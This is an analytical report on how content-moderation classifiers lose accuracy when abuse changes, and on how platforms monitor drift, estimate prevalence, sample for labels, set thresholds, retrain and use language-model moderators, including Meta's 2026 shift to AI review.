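The results from Rabanser and colleagues probably overstate how well drift tests would work on abuse. They used images, not text, and they state that their approach does not defend against worst-case attacks. Offenders who repeat whatever gets through select for posts that look normal to the classifier.

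An alarm also does not necessarily mean that detection has got worse. In one test, the old and new data showed the same objects from different angles. The method correctly found a shift, but the classifier was just as accurate as before. To identify harmful shifts, Rabanser and colleagues trained a second model to tell old data from new, then obtained true labels only for the examples it most confidently identified as new. If the original classifier does badly on those, the shift is harmful. This required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the images in the sample. On a platform, however, the most distinctively new posts may be harmless comments about the news, so this check could miss the abuse.

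### Watching the scores

The platform already scores every post, so it can track the average score, the share of posts above the threshold and the classifier's uncertainty with little extra computation. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy, −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s), where s is the score read as a probability. A post that scores 0.5 has an entropy of 1, and one that scores 0.01 has an entropy of about 0.08. If average entropy rises, the classifier is uncertain about more posts.

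Monitoring scores works when the classifier is uncertain about new abuse. But an insult made of harmless words may score 0.01, and the classifier is then confidently wrong. Scores are less useful when the classifier is worse at recognising the new abuse. In the worked example, the share of posts flagged rises from 0.60% to 0.90% because the classifier catches 30% of the new type. If it caught none, the share would stay at 0.60%.

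### Inferring prevalence from the flag rate

Platforms can also use the flag rate to estimate prevalence. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a model that has reliably diagnosed pneumonia in 0.1% of patients and suddenly diagnoses it in 5%. Their method, black-box shift estimation, uses the model's known error rates to estimate how many patients are actually ill. It needs no labels for the new data and no access to the model's internals.

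With two classes, the derivation takes one line. Let a be the flag rate, r recall, f the false positive rate (the share of harmless posts that the classifier wrongly flags) and π prevalence. Flags come either from abusive posts or from harmless ones, so a = rπ + f(1 − π), and therefore

π = (a − f) / (r − f)

The platform measures r and f on old labelled data and a on today's posts. In the base case, r is 80% and f is 0.2%. The table shows the formula's results for the worked shock and its two variants.

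| | Before | Extra abuse all of old type | The shock | New type missed completely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag rate | 0.599% | 1.397% | 0.897% | 0.597% |
| Inferred prevalence | 0.50% | 1.50% | 0.87% | 0.50% |
| True prevalence | 0.50% | 1.50% | 1.50% | 1.50% |

The formula is exact when the extra abuse is of the old type (pure prior shift). In the shock, it gives (0.897 − 0.2) / (80 − 0.2), or about 0.87%, when the true rate is 1.5%, because it still uses a recall of 80% after recall has fallen to 47%. The correct recall would give 1.5%, but the platform would need labels to know that recall had changed. If the classifier misses the new type completely, the estimate does not change.

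A change in the false positive rate also distorts the estimate. If f rose from 0.2% to 0.3% with no change in abuse, the formula would give a prevalence of 0.62% instead of 0.5%.

Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value as the samples grow, even if the classifier is biased or inaccurate. The main conditions are that abusive and harmless posts each look as they did before and that r differs from f. But if r and f are close, the formula divides by a small number. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that this kind of inversion might amplify small errors in the measured rates.

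The method of Saerens and colleagues avoids the division. It starts from the old prevalence, corrects every score for it, takes the average corrected score as the new prevalence and repeats until the estimate stops changing. The method assumes that the classifier is still reasonably accurate on the new data, which is least certain when drift is abrupt. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), later work rarely mentions this assumption.

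### User reports and appeals

User reports give the platform free labels and can reveal abuse that the classifier scores as harmless. But the people who report are not a random sample of those who see abuse. Dobi and colleagues note that people under-report many harms, that some users do not report content they were looking for, and that rare kinds of abuse draw too few reports to reveal a trend. A jump in reports can also have a cause unrelated to abuse, as Amazon's million mistaken reports to NCMEC showed.

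Appeals reveal wrongful removals but almost nothing about missed abuse. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), appeals over spam removals rose that quarter after a bug caused the company to remove too much.

Appeals are valuable mainly because someone other than the classifier reviews the decision, but this may be less true than it used to be. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reports that Meta is sending more of its human review requests to large language models. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban is often through more AI. If the second model resembles the first, it will tend to confirm the first one's mistakes, so a low rate of successful appeals will be weak evidence that the classifier is accurate.

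Outside groups sometimes run their own counts of abuse. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a report in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Meta reported stable prevalence for most kinds of abuse. Both could be right, because Meta announced changes in January 2025 to allow more speech, and its prevalence figure leaves out comments that no longer break a rule, even if an outside group considers them hateful.

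### Judging a random sample

The most reliable monitor is a random sample of what people see, with a careful judgement of each item. The difficulty is that abuse is rare. In a simple random sample of n items, the 95% interval for prevalence π is about ±1.96 √[π(1 − π)/n]. For the interval to be within a fraction d of π, the sample has to contain

n = 1.96² (1 − π) / (π d²)

items. Facebook's hate speech prevalence in 2021 was about 0.05% of views, according to Rosen. At that level, an interval of plus or minus 20% takes about 192,000 items, of which only about 96 would be hateful. At 30 seconds each, reviewers would need 1,600 hours. An interval of plus or minus 10% would take four times as many.

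Detecting a large shock takes far fewer labels than measuring the rate of missed abuse precisely. In the worked example, the abuse the classifier misses rises from about 0.1% to 0.8% of the posts left up. A random sample of 5,000 of those posts, which takes 42 hours to label, would contain about 5 abusive posts before the shock and about 40 after it. Chance would almost never produce such a difference. A platform that cannot label enough posts for a precise estimate every week could therefore still label enough to detect a large shock.

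Stratified sampling reduces the number of labels needed for a precise estimate. The platform divides posts into groups by score, samples the high-scoring group more heavily, and then weights each group's result by its true share of posts. Suppose 0.05% of posts are abusive and the base-case classifier flags 0.24% of all posts. About one flagged post in six is abusive, compared with one in 10,000 of the rest. The best split is then about 3,700 labels for flagged posts and 41,800 for unflagged ones, less than a quarter of the 192,000 needed without stratification. However, the unflagged sample would contain only about four abusive posts, and most of the uncertainty comes from them.

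When the classifier drifts, a stratified estimate stays right on average but becomes less precise. If recall fell from 80% to 40% in this example, the interval would widen from about ±20% to ±33%. Dobi and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated Pinterest's system, which gives each item its own chance of selection instead of using groups. As they made the model's scores less informative, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, but the interval became 27% wider and then 63% wider. Relying too heavily on the scores can also widen the interval. In the simulation, choosing items by the fourth power of the score instead of the score itself made the interval 2.9 times as wide. New abuse tends to score low, so a sample tilted heavily towards high scores will rarely include it, and the few examples it does include get very large weights.

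Label delay limits all of this. If reviewers can judge 10,000 items a day, a sample of 192,000 takes them 19 days. If abuse tripled halfway through, the platform would see only a doubling, almost three weeks after sampling began. At Pinterest, a large language model labels the sample in less than 24 hours, where people took days to weeks. The company labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each of three policy areas. The smallest week-to-week change it can reliably detect is 5% to 6.5%, and the system pages an employee when a change is larger than that. A sudden tripling would raise the seven-day average by 29% on the first day, so it should set off an alarm immediately.

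Faster labels also contain errors, so the formula for inferring prevalence from the flag rate applies to the labeller as well as the classifier. If true prevalence is 0.1% and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless items as abusive, about half of the items it marks are harmless. Pinterest therefore treats a sudden rise in measured prevalence as suspect. Its system relabels the same items, and specialists check those that affect the result most before anyone accepts the change as real. This is sensible in normal conditions, but it delays the response to a real shock. If the labeller also fails to recognise the new abuse, measured prevalence will not rise and these checks will not start.

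Few people outside the platforms can see how they monitor drift. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) found only three platforms that published prevalence figures: Facebook, YouTube and Snap. Pinterest keeps its absolute prevalence levels confidential.

### Seven monitors on the same data

Xin and colleagues built DriftGuard, a system that runs monitors needing few resources alongside others needing more. Each monitor compares a new batch of comments with a reference batch, and an alarm from any of them triggers an update of the classifier. They tested it on Civil Comments and DynaHate, as described earlier. The first test used 6,500 comments from 2017. For the second, they trained the model, DistilRoBERTa, on 12,000 comments from the Jigsaw collection and tested it on 3,000 DynaHate examples.

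The table gives the change that each monitor recorded, with alarms in bold. Shares are fractions of all comments in the batch.

| Monitor | Alarm threshold | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance between the texts (Jensen-Shannon) | 0.30 | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Share of comments attacking an identity | 0.005 | **+0.033** | no labels |
| Average identity-attack rating | 0.01 | **+0.031** | no labels |
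| Average entropy | 0.03 | +0.007 | **+0.219** |
| Average toxicity score | 0.03 | −0.001 | **+0.141** |
| Share of comments flagged | not given | −0.001 | **+0.165** |
| Share of comments toxic but missed | 0.005 | **+0.012** | **+0.131** |

The overall text distance raised no alarm on either dataset, and Xin and colleagues conclude that platforms need several monitors. On Civil Comments, all four monitors that work without labels stayed below their thresholds. The three that raised an alarm all relied on human labels, which a live platform would not have when the comments arrived. Xin and colleagues suggest substitutes such as delayed reviews or disagreement between models, but did not test any.

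The thresholds are also hard to carry over to a real platform. Half of the Civil Comments test set was toxic. If only 0.5% had been toxic, the same loss of recall would have raised missed toxic comments, as a share of all comments, by about 0.0001, a fortieth of the alarm threshold. The threshold is low enough, though, for chance to set it off. If the reference batch was also about 6,500 comments, the monitor would raise a false alarm roughly one time in eight. The paper reports no test on data without a shift, which would have measured the false alarm rate.

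After an alarm, DriftGuard updates the model on 800 labelled examples. It aims for 280 toxic comments that the model scored low, 200 toxic comments about identity that also scored low, 200 harmless comments that scored high and 120 comments with uncertain scores. The researchers compared this "hard mix" with no update and with an update on 800 random comments, balanced between toxic and harmless. They ran each update three times and averaged the results.

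| | No update | Random 800 | Hard mix 800 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Civil Comments** | | | |
| Recall | 84.5% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| Toxic but missed, share of all comments | 7.7% | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| Average F1 | 0.815 | 0.824 | 0.823 |
| Accuracy | 81.5% | 82.4% | 83.3% |
| **DynaHate** | | | |
| Recall | 71.1% | 81.7% | 85.2% |
| Toxic but missed, share of all comments | 15.9% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| Average F1 | 0.533 | 0.526 | 0.534 |
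| Accuracy | 55.7% | 58.6% | 60.1% |

The hard mix had the best recall and accuracy on both datasets, but the random update left fewer toxic comments undetected on both and had a slightly higher F1 on Civil Comments. The paper explains this as a trade-off, but the random update's recall and missed share (undetected toxic comments as a share of the test set) cannot both be right if all three models were tested on the same comments. On Civil Comments, its recall of 85.0% and missed share of 5.0% imply that a third of the test set was toxic, while the other models' figures imply half. On DynaHate, its figures imply 43% and the other models' imply 55%. If the recall figures are right, the hard mix was better on both measures. If the missed shares are right, the random update had a recall of about 90% on Civil Comments and 86% on DynaHate, and was better at finding abuse.

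The comparison with no update is more reliable, and its results differ between the two datasets. On Civil Comments, the published figures imply that the hard mix raised recall by about three points while the share of harmless comments flagged stayed at about 21%. On DynaHate, recall rose by 14 points, but that share also rose, from about 63% to 71%. Much of the recall gain came from flagging more comments overall, so F1 hardly changed.

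The figure of 800 examples also understates the labelling needed, because someone must first find out which low-scoring comments are toxic. In the base case, missed abuse is 0.1% of posts, so finding 480 examples by random review would mean reading about 480,000 posts. Even in the worked example of a shock, it would take about 60,000.

### When the measurement itself changes

Prevalence estimates can move because the people or models that label the samples have changed. Meta's recent reports contain several examples.

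| Period | Change in measured prevalence | Meta's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April–June 2024 | Violent content up on Facebook | Better training for labellers |
| July–September 2025 | Nudity and violent content up on Facebook and Instagram, bullying up on Facebook | Largely reviewer training and new review workflows |
| October–December 2025 | Nudity on Instagram up from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% | Reviewer training and new review workflows |
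| October–December 2025 | Violent content on Facebook down from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| Late 2025 to April–June 2026 | Nudity on Facebook down from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% | Language models that closed gaps in enforcement |
| Late 2025 to April–June 2026 | Violent content up by 0.05 points on Facebook and Instagram | Real-world events |

The figures for the third quarter of 2025 come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Social Media Today reports that Meta had also attributed an earlier rise in nudity to better measurement.

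Measured nudity on Instagram rose by about half in one quarter, and Meta wrote only that it "appeared to increase". Its explanation, better reviewer training, is plausible because better-trained reviewers would recognise more violations, but a real increase of the same size would have produced the same figures. Meta could tell the two apart by having the retrained reviewers relabel part of the previous quarter's sample. If they also find about 0.10% there, the prevalence of nudity on the platform has not changed. Meta's summary includes no such comparison. If Meta is right, its earlier figures were too low, and the labels used to train its classifiers probably contained too few violations.

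Averages over long periods can also hide short failures. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for what the company called a very brief period. If that period was three days, the quarter's false positives would have risen by only about 3%, and a precision of 90% would have fallen to about 89.7%. Nobody could have noticed the bug from the published quarterly figure, although twice as many people were losing harmless posts during those three days.

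Meta announced in March 2026 that it had begun using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. Those reports show the fall in nudity on Facebook, which Meta attributes to better enforcement by language models. Meta does not mention the new measurement method in its overview. The fall may well be real, but enforcement and measurement changed at about the same time, and the published figures do not separate the two effects.

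AI labelling has clear advantages for detecting drift, as Pinterest's daily estimates show, but it is risky if the labeller misses the same abuse as the classifier. In the worked shock, the classifier leaves up 8,000 abusive posts, 7,000 of them of the new type. A labeller that recognised 90% of abuse, and whose mistakes were independent of the classifier's, would estimate that about 0.7% of the remaining posts were abusive. A labeller that recognised 90% of the old type but none of the new posts that the classifier had missed would estimate 0.09%, the same as before the shock.

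Pinterest reduces this risk by having people recheck part of its sample and by keeping the labelling model separate from the models that enforce its rules. It also relabels old samples from time to time when policies change, to keep the series comparable. When the company replaces the model whose scores guide the sampling, it runs the old and new versions together and checks that the estimates agree. A platform switching from human to AI labelling could similarly have both label the same samples for a few months before it relies on the new series.

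## How detection is restored

When a monitor raises an alarm, the platform has few or no labelled examples of the new abuse. Its staff can still add a hash, write a rule or move a threshold, often within minutes. Retraining is much slower. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (Ahmed, Qin and Huang, 2026), a paper from Meta, estimates that collecting data, labelling it and training a model typically takes weeks. The quick fixes limit the damage in the meantime but cause errors of their own.

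### New hashes and rules

A new hash entry requires one file that a person has confirmed as abusive. Matching software then finds copies of that file, but it does not detect new material. If someone mistakenly adds a harmless picture that 20,000 people have posted, the software flags all 20,000 posts.

A rule is a condition that an engineer writes by hand, such as blocking a link or sending every post with a certain phrase to review. In the worked example of a shock, 15,000 of a million posts are abusive. The classifier catches 4,000 of the 5,000 abusive posts of the old type and 3,000 of the 10,000 of the new type, or 7,000 in total. Suppose that 60% of the new posts share a phrase, and that the classifier is equally likely to catch new posts with and without it. A rule that sends every post with that phrase to review would raise the total caught to 11,200, and recall from 47% to 75%.

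A rule that flags a phrase also flags the harmless posts that contain it. If 0.05% of harmless posts do, the rule wrongly flags about 490. If the phrase comes from the news and appears in 2% of harmless posts, the rule wrongly flags 19,700, more than three for every abusive post it matches. Offenders can also drop the phrase, and then the rule flags only harmless posts. An expiry date on every rule would force somebody to check whether it still works.

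### Choosing a threshold by cost

Lowering the threshold catches more abuse of every type and flags more harmless posts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a post is abusive, C_FP the cost of removing a harmless post and C_FN the cost of leaving an abusive one up. Removing the post costs (1 − p) · C_FP on average, and leaving it up costs p · C_FN. Removal is cheaper if

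(1 − p) · C_FP < p · C_FN

Adding p · C_FP to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed abusive post does twice as much harm as a wrong removal, the platform should remove every post with an estimated probability of abuse above 1/3. If it does 99 times as much harm, the threshold is 1%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so the platform has to choose that ratio but doesn't have to value the harms in euros. It needs a different ratio for threats than for rude jokes.

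Prevalence does not appear in the formula because it is already part of p. After a pure prior shift, the platform can correct the scores with the method of Saerens and colleagues and keep the same threshold. But if abuse starts to look different, the scores are no longer good estimates of p, and the formula gives the wrong answer even with the right costs.

In that case the platform has to count errors on a labelled sample. Suppose that, in the worked example, a lower threshold would raise recall from 80% to 90% on the old type of abuse and from 30% to 50% on the new type, but would also raise the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged from 0.2% to 1%. The platform would catch 2,500 more abusive posts and wrongly flag 7,880 more harmless ones, or about 3.2 harmless posts for each extra abusive post caught. If a missed post is only twice as bad as a wrong removal, the platform should leave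 the threshold where it is.

### Too few reviewers

Human review is a third option besides removing a post and leaving it up. Let R be the cost of one review, and assume for simplicity that reviewers are always right. Review is cheaper than leaving the post up if R < p · C_FN, and cheaper than removing it if R < (1 − p) · C_FP. The platform should therefore review posts with

R / C_FN < p < 1 − R / C_FP

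When a shock fills the queue, reviewers cannot check every post in this range. Reviewing one post then takes time from a more doubtful one, so each review effectively costs more than the reviewer's pay. The platform can raise R in the formula until the range contains only as many posts as its reviewers can handle. The table shows the result if a missed post costs €10 and a wrong removal €5.

| Effective cost of a review | Leave up | Review | Remove automatically |
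| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €0.50 | below 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.90 | above 0.90 |
| €1 | below 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.80 | above 0.80 |
| €2 | below 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.60 | above 0.60 |
| €3.33 or more | below 0.33 | nothing | above 0.33 |

With fewer reviewers, the platform should remove more posts automatically, as YouTube did in 2020, and leave more doubtful posts up without review. If it keeps the old thresholds and lets the queue grow, every waiting post in effect stays up, including those with a score of 0.85.

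Sometimes a platform cannot act automatically. An EU rule, for example, requires a person to confirm novel material before a company reports it. The platform can then only choose what to review first, usually by multiplying the probability of abuse by the harm it would do. Reordering the queue requires no new labels, but new abuse tends to score low, so reviewers may never reach it. Reserving part of the queue for user reports and randomly chosen posts reduces this problem, but reviewers then miss some abuse that the classifier would have ranked near the top.

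### Retraining on recent labels

To improve the classifier itself, engineers usually retrain it on a sliding window, meaning a fixed number of days of the most recent labelled posts. Suppose labels take 14 days to arrive. Thirty days after offenders suddenly change their behaviour, the labels cover only the first 16 days of the new abuse. Those days make up 9% of a 180-day window and more than half of a 30-day window, but the shorter window contains far fewer examples overall.

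The limited evidence favours training on recent data. Retraining on recent months helped with the Italian tweets, and adding older data did not. Jin and colleagues conclude that training data should be close in time to the posts being scored, and that more data does not help by itself. The German newspaper experiment suggests that dropping old data may do little harm, since classifiers trained on later comments did about as well on earlier ones. But both experiments are small, and a short training window would contain no examples of abuse that returns only at elections.

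Jin and colleagues also describe a 2022 study by McGillivray and colleagues that detected abuse effectively with a smaller, older training set. The study used a list of words that had gained or lost an offensive meaning between 2019 and 2020. Compiling such a list may be quicker than labelling thousands of posts.

Continual learning means updating the existing model on new examples instead of training it again from scratch. This takes less computation, but the update can overwrite what the model had learned, which researchers call forgetting. Suppose an update on the new type alone raises recall on that type from 30% to 85% but lowers recall on the old type from 80% to 50%. During the shock, total recall rises from 47% to 73%. If the new type later shrinks to 500 posts, the updated classifier has a total recall of 53%, while the original classifier would have had 75%.

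The usual protection is replay, in which engineers mix a sample of old examples into each update. They also need to test every version on old and new posts before releasing it, because updates do not always help. When Ahmed and colleagues retrained two cooperating models in rounds, their F1 for recognising legitimate advertisements fell from 0.748 to 0.723 in the second round, then rose to 0.793 in the third.

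Active learning tries to make each label more useful by choosing which posts people judge. A common method picks posts with scores near the threshold, so it would never select new abuse that the classifier confidently scores as harmless. DriftGuard's update on 800 chosen comments raised recall on both of its test sets but also made the classifier wrongly flag more comments on one of them.

Another method is to label posts that resemble known abuse. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) did this with Bluesky posts in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* They judged 2.7% of a random sample to be abusive, compared with 34.6% of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had not labelled but that were closest in meaning to posts it had. Labelling the same number of posts would therefore find about 13 times as much abuse with this method as with random sampling. Because the method looks for posts similar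 to known abuse, it would probably do much less well with a form of abuse unlike any the platform has seen.

### Labels that the old classifier chose

Retraining can also make a classifier worse, because the old classifier largely determines which posts people label. In the worked example of a shock, reviewers confirm 3,000 posts of the new type and never see the other 7,000. If engineers label every unflagged post harmless, the training data contain 3,000 new-type posts labelled abusive and 7,000 labelled harmless.

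A new classifier that can recognise the type but cannot tell these two groups apart will give each such post a 30% chance of being abusive. With a threshold of 1/3, it will flag none of them, so retraining will have cut recall on the new type from 30% to zero. The next round of training data will then label all 10,000 posts as harmless, and their scores will fall towards zero.

Leaving unreviewed posts out of the training data avoids the false labels, but the data then still contain few of the classifier's misses.

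A better remedy is to train on a random sample of unflagged posts, like the one used for monitoring. Of the roughly 40 abusive posts in a daily sample of 5,000, about 35 would be the new type. Each labelled post represents about 200 unflagged ones, so engineers can give it a weight of 200 in training. After two weeks they would have nearly 500 examples of the new abuse that the classifier misses. Labelling the sample takes 42 hours of work a day, which a large platform can staff but a small one probably cannot.

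Labels made by models can have the same bias. Ahmed and colleagues trained their system on roughly 120,000 advertisements, most of them labelled by a larger model whose mistakes the smaller one could learn. Meta trains its moderation language models on past decisions by human reviewers, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on the Financial Times. Earlier classifiers and user reports selected many of the posts those reviewers saw. As language models take over more of the review, they will also produce more of the labels for their successors.

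### From a few examples to a written rule

Companies have long wanted to avoid spending weeks labelling examples. In December 2021 Meta announced Few-Shot Learner, a system that could start from a short description of a new rule and few or no labelled examples. Meta claimed the system could act on new kinds of harmful content within weeks instead of months.

In August 2023 OpenAI described using its language model GPT-4 for moderation. A policy expert writes a rule and labels a small set of posts, GPT-4 labels the same posts from the written rule, and the expert reviews the disagreements and clarifies the rule's wording. OpenAI, reporting on its own system, claimed that this cut the time needed to change a policy from months to hours, but found that well-trained human moderators were more accurate.

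Since late 2025, anyone has been able to run a model built to judge text against a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two such open models, which give a verdict and the reasoning behind it. The operator can change the rule by editing the policy, whereas a conventional classifier has to infer the rule from thousands of labelled examples.

Editing the classifier's written instructions is the most direct repair for concept shift, where the same post now deserves a different label. It helps less when offenders invent a new kind of abuse, because someone still has to notice and describe it. An edit also takes effect on every post at once, so a careless one can do as much damage as a bad rule.

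OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports how often each model labelled a text correctly under several policies at once. The larger open model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5 Thinking and 52.2% for an internal OpenAI tool. The test is strict because a mistake on any policy counts as failure. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each.

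OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its reasoning models, which it considers too slow and expensive to run on everything a platform receives. Its own system first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, then runs the reasoning model on that content. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of the computing power.

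This two-stage design can still miss new abuse. If the first stage were the drifted classifier from the worked example, with its old threshold, only 30% of the new abuse would reach the second-stage model that could recognise it. The first stage needs a threshold low enough to pass on most posts that could be abusive, which makes the second stage more expensive to run.

Other researchers have found ways to make rules editable with less computation. *CoPE* (2025) describes a 9-billion-parameter model that reads a policy and a text and outputs a single 0 or 1, without written reasoning. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares each post with a library of past cases and labels it by a vote among the most similar ones. Changing a policy means relabelling cases in the library. On posts from the Chinese network RedNote, the highest precision for any category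 was 86.8% and the highest recall was 90.1%. However, the system would have no similar case to retrieve for a truly new form of abuse.

Ahmed and colleagues still trained a classifier, but without real examples of abuse. One model summarises an advertisement and the page it links to, and a second compares the summaries with the written rule. A third generates synthetic summaries of misleading advertisements from legitimate ones. Trained only on real legitimate advertisements and these synthetic examples, the system scored an F1 of 0.936 on misleading advertisements, compared with 0.937 when trained with real violations.

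That is an impressive result, but the task was easy in one respect, because a language model given only the written rule already scored 0.918 without any training. However, that model wrongly flagged 48% of legitimate advertisements. Training cut this to 19% when it included real violations and 22% when it did not. Judging by the published figures, about 77% of the test set, as the researchers weighted it, was misleading. If only 5% of a platform's advertisements were misleading, about four in five flags from the best version would be wrong.

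### Outside tests

*CoPE* points out that models that read policies are hard to compare because the right label for a post depends on the policy, and most public test sets omit the guidelines their labellers followed. Majumdar and colleagues reduced this problem by using Bluesky's published label definitions and guidelines. Bluesky does not disclose the detailed rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers added those of Hive, the outside provider that automates six of the nine main labels. They judged 1,000 random posts by hand and gave the models all of these rules. They also tested models trained for AI safety, such as Llama Guard and Shieldstral, which companies built mainly to screen conversations with chatbots.

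| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 100% | 12% | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 (open) | 42% | 67% | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 (open) | 30% | 83% | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% | 0.41 |
| Llama Guard 4 (safety model) | 16% | 50% | 0.24 |
| Shieldstral (safety model) | 7% | 96% | 0.13 |

Gemini's F1 is almost three times that of Bluesky's system, but the two make different mistakes. Judging by the published rates, Gemini caught 16 of 24 abusive posts and wrongly flagged 13 harmless ones, while Bluesky's system caught 3 and wrongly flagged none. Counting each missed post as two errors and each wrong removal as one gives Gemini 29 errors and Bluesky's system 42. Reversing the weights gives Gemini 34 and Bluesky's system 21. A platform could reasonably use Gemini to select posts for a review queue without letting it remove posts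 by itself.

The scores are also uncertain because there were so few abusive posts, and the 95% interval for Gemini's recall runs from about 47% to 82%. The researchers, rather than professional moderators, assigned the reference labels. But the large gap between Bluesky's recall and that of the general models is unlikely to be due to chance, since even the lower end of Gemini's interval is far above Bluesky's 12%.

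Adding detailed rules, with the specific exceptions and boundaries for each label, roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. When the researchers replaced these rules with ten typical past cases per label, Gemini's F1 was almost the same, at 0.59, but its costs were 2.7 times as high. Choosing the past cases most similar to each post gave worse results because the models then flagged too many posts. Nearly all of those cases were violations, so the models compared even harmless posts with similar abusive ones. This may be why Lu and colleagues did better with a library of labelled precedents.

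Different models mostly agreed with each other, and where they did not, the right answer was often unclear. Two of the researchers reviewed cases where Gemma 4 and another open model, Qwen 3.5, disagreed, and their agreement on which model had decided better was only fair (a Cohen's kappa of 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). One model might label a post rude while the other cited an exception and allowed it. A platform that switches between two equally accurate models could therefore change the outcome for many users.

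Checking every Bluesky post with Gemini 3.5 could cost up to about $46,000 a day. The model cost up to $49 for the benchmark's 4,000 posts, and Bluesky's users wrote 1.14 billion posts between March and December 2025, about 3.7 million a day. Gemma 4, running on the researchers' own machines, processed about 49 posts with images a minute, so keeping up with that volume would take more than 50 copies of their set-up.

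Majumdar and colleagues did not test the main selling point, because they did not change the policy and measure the effect. The rules in the test were also short, at about 3,000 words, compared with more than 26,000 for Meta's.

OpenAI's open models have had mixed results in tests on chatbot conversations. In *BELLS-O* (2026), the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard detected between 71% and 99% of harmful answers, depending on the category. Qwen3Guard, a smaller safety model, detected more in 10 of 11 categories on its strict setting, though these rates do not account for false alarms. In *Iris Content Guard* (2026), a test by the developers of a competing model, dedicated safety models, including both of OpenAI's, scored more than 10 points of F1 below the developers' own model and used at least twice the computing power.

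General models can also fail by refusing to answer. In *GMP* (2026), a benchmark with changing rules, the ordinary gpt-oss-20b, the base for OpenAI's smaller safeguard model, gave no usable answer for more than 90% of items, mostly because it returned nothing. A platform that treated an empty answer as "harmless" would leave up the posts that had triggered the refusal.

### Meta's rollout in 2026

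The largest known use of language models for enforcement is at Meta. Meta (2026) said in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, published in March, that it would switch to the new systems wherever they consistently did better than its existing methods, and would rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms that had supplied reviewers. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), language models had taken over half of human review requests by June and are due to handle nine in ten tasks for some types of content by the end of the year.

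Meta's reported gains come from its own early tests:

| Area | Reported result |
| --- | --- |
| Attempts to steal login details | 5,000 a day found that no review team had caught |
| Adult sexual solicitation | Twice as much found as by review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes |
| Advertisements with scams and other serious violations | 7% fewer views |
| Languages | Those of 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages |

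Most of these figures lack the base numbers needed to judge them. Finding twice as much solicitation could mean raising recall from 40% to 80% or from 5% to 10%. The 7% figure is the most informative because it measures what users saw after a broader test, but 93% of those views remained. For scale, Meta removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, or about 436,000 a day, although these are not the same as attempts to steal login details.

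Meta says it compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before using the system. This is a reasonable test of whether a model applies known rules correctly. It is a weaker test of how well the model handles abrupt drift, because experienced reviewers also need time to recognise a new form of abuse, and the comparison covers only the posts that somebody selected for it.

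Meta also promised that the new systems would respond faster to real-world events. In the first half of 2026, the share of views that were of violent and graphic content rose by about a third on Facebook and about half on Instagram, which Meta attributes to such events. The rollout was only partly complete, and the increase might have been larger without it, but the rise does not support the claim of a faster response.

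The Decoder reports that the change should save Meta billions of dollars a year. Meta denies that cost is the reason and cites quality instead. One employee told the Financial Times that there is too little oversight for such a fast rollout. No outside group has tested the systems on Meta's own content, so the evidence comes from the company's figures and its employees' accounts.

Meta also changed the underlying model during the rollout. The Decoder reports that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and support, then told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark. Changing models can shift scores and change which posts get flagged, even if offenders do nothing new. The thresholds and error rates measured with Gemini would not carry over, so Meta would have to measure them again.

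## How long recovery took

Platforms announce repairs far more often than they publish how long the repairs took. Recovery time runs from the start of a shock until detection returns to its earlier level by a stated measure. It has five stages: someone notices that detection has got worse, staff agree what the new abuse is and which rule it breaks, reviewers collect labelled examples, engineers deploy a repair, and staff confirm with an independent measure that the repair worked.

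Public records sometimes show when a platform first noticed a problem, and often when it made its first repair, because companies tend to announce repairs. They almost never show how long staff debated a definition or waited for labels. Confirmation that a classifier recovered is even rarer, because it requires a sample or an outside test from both before and after the shock.

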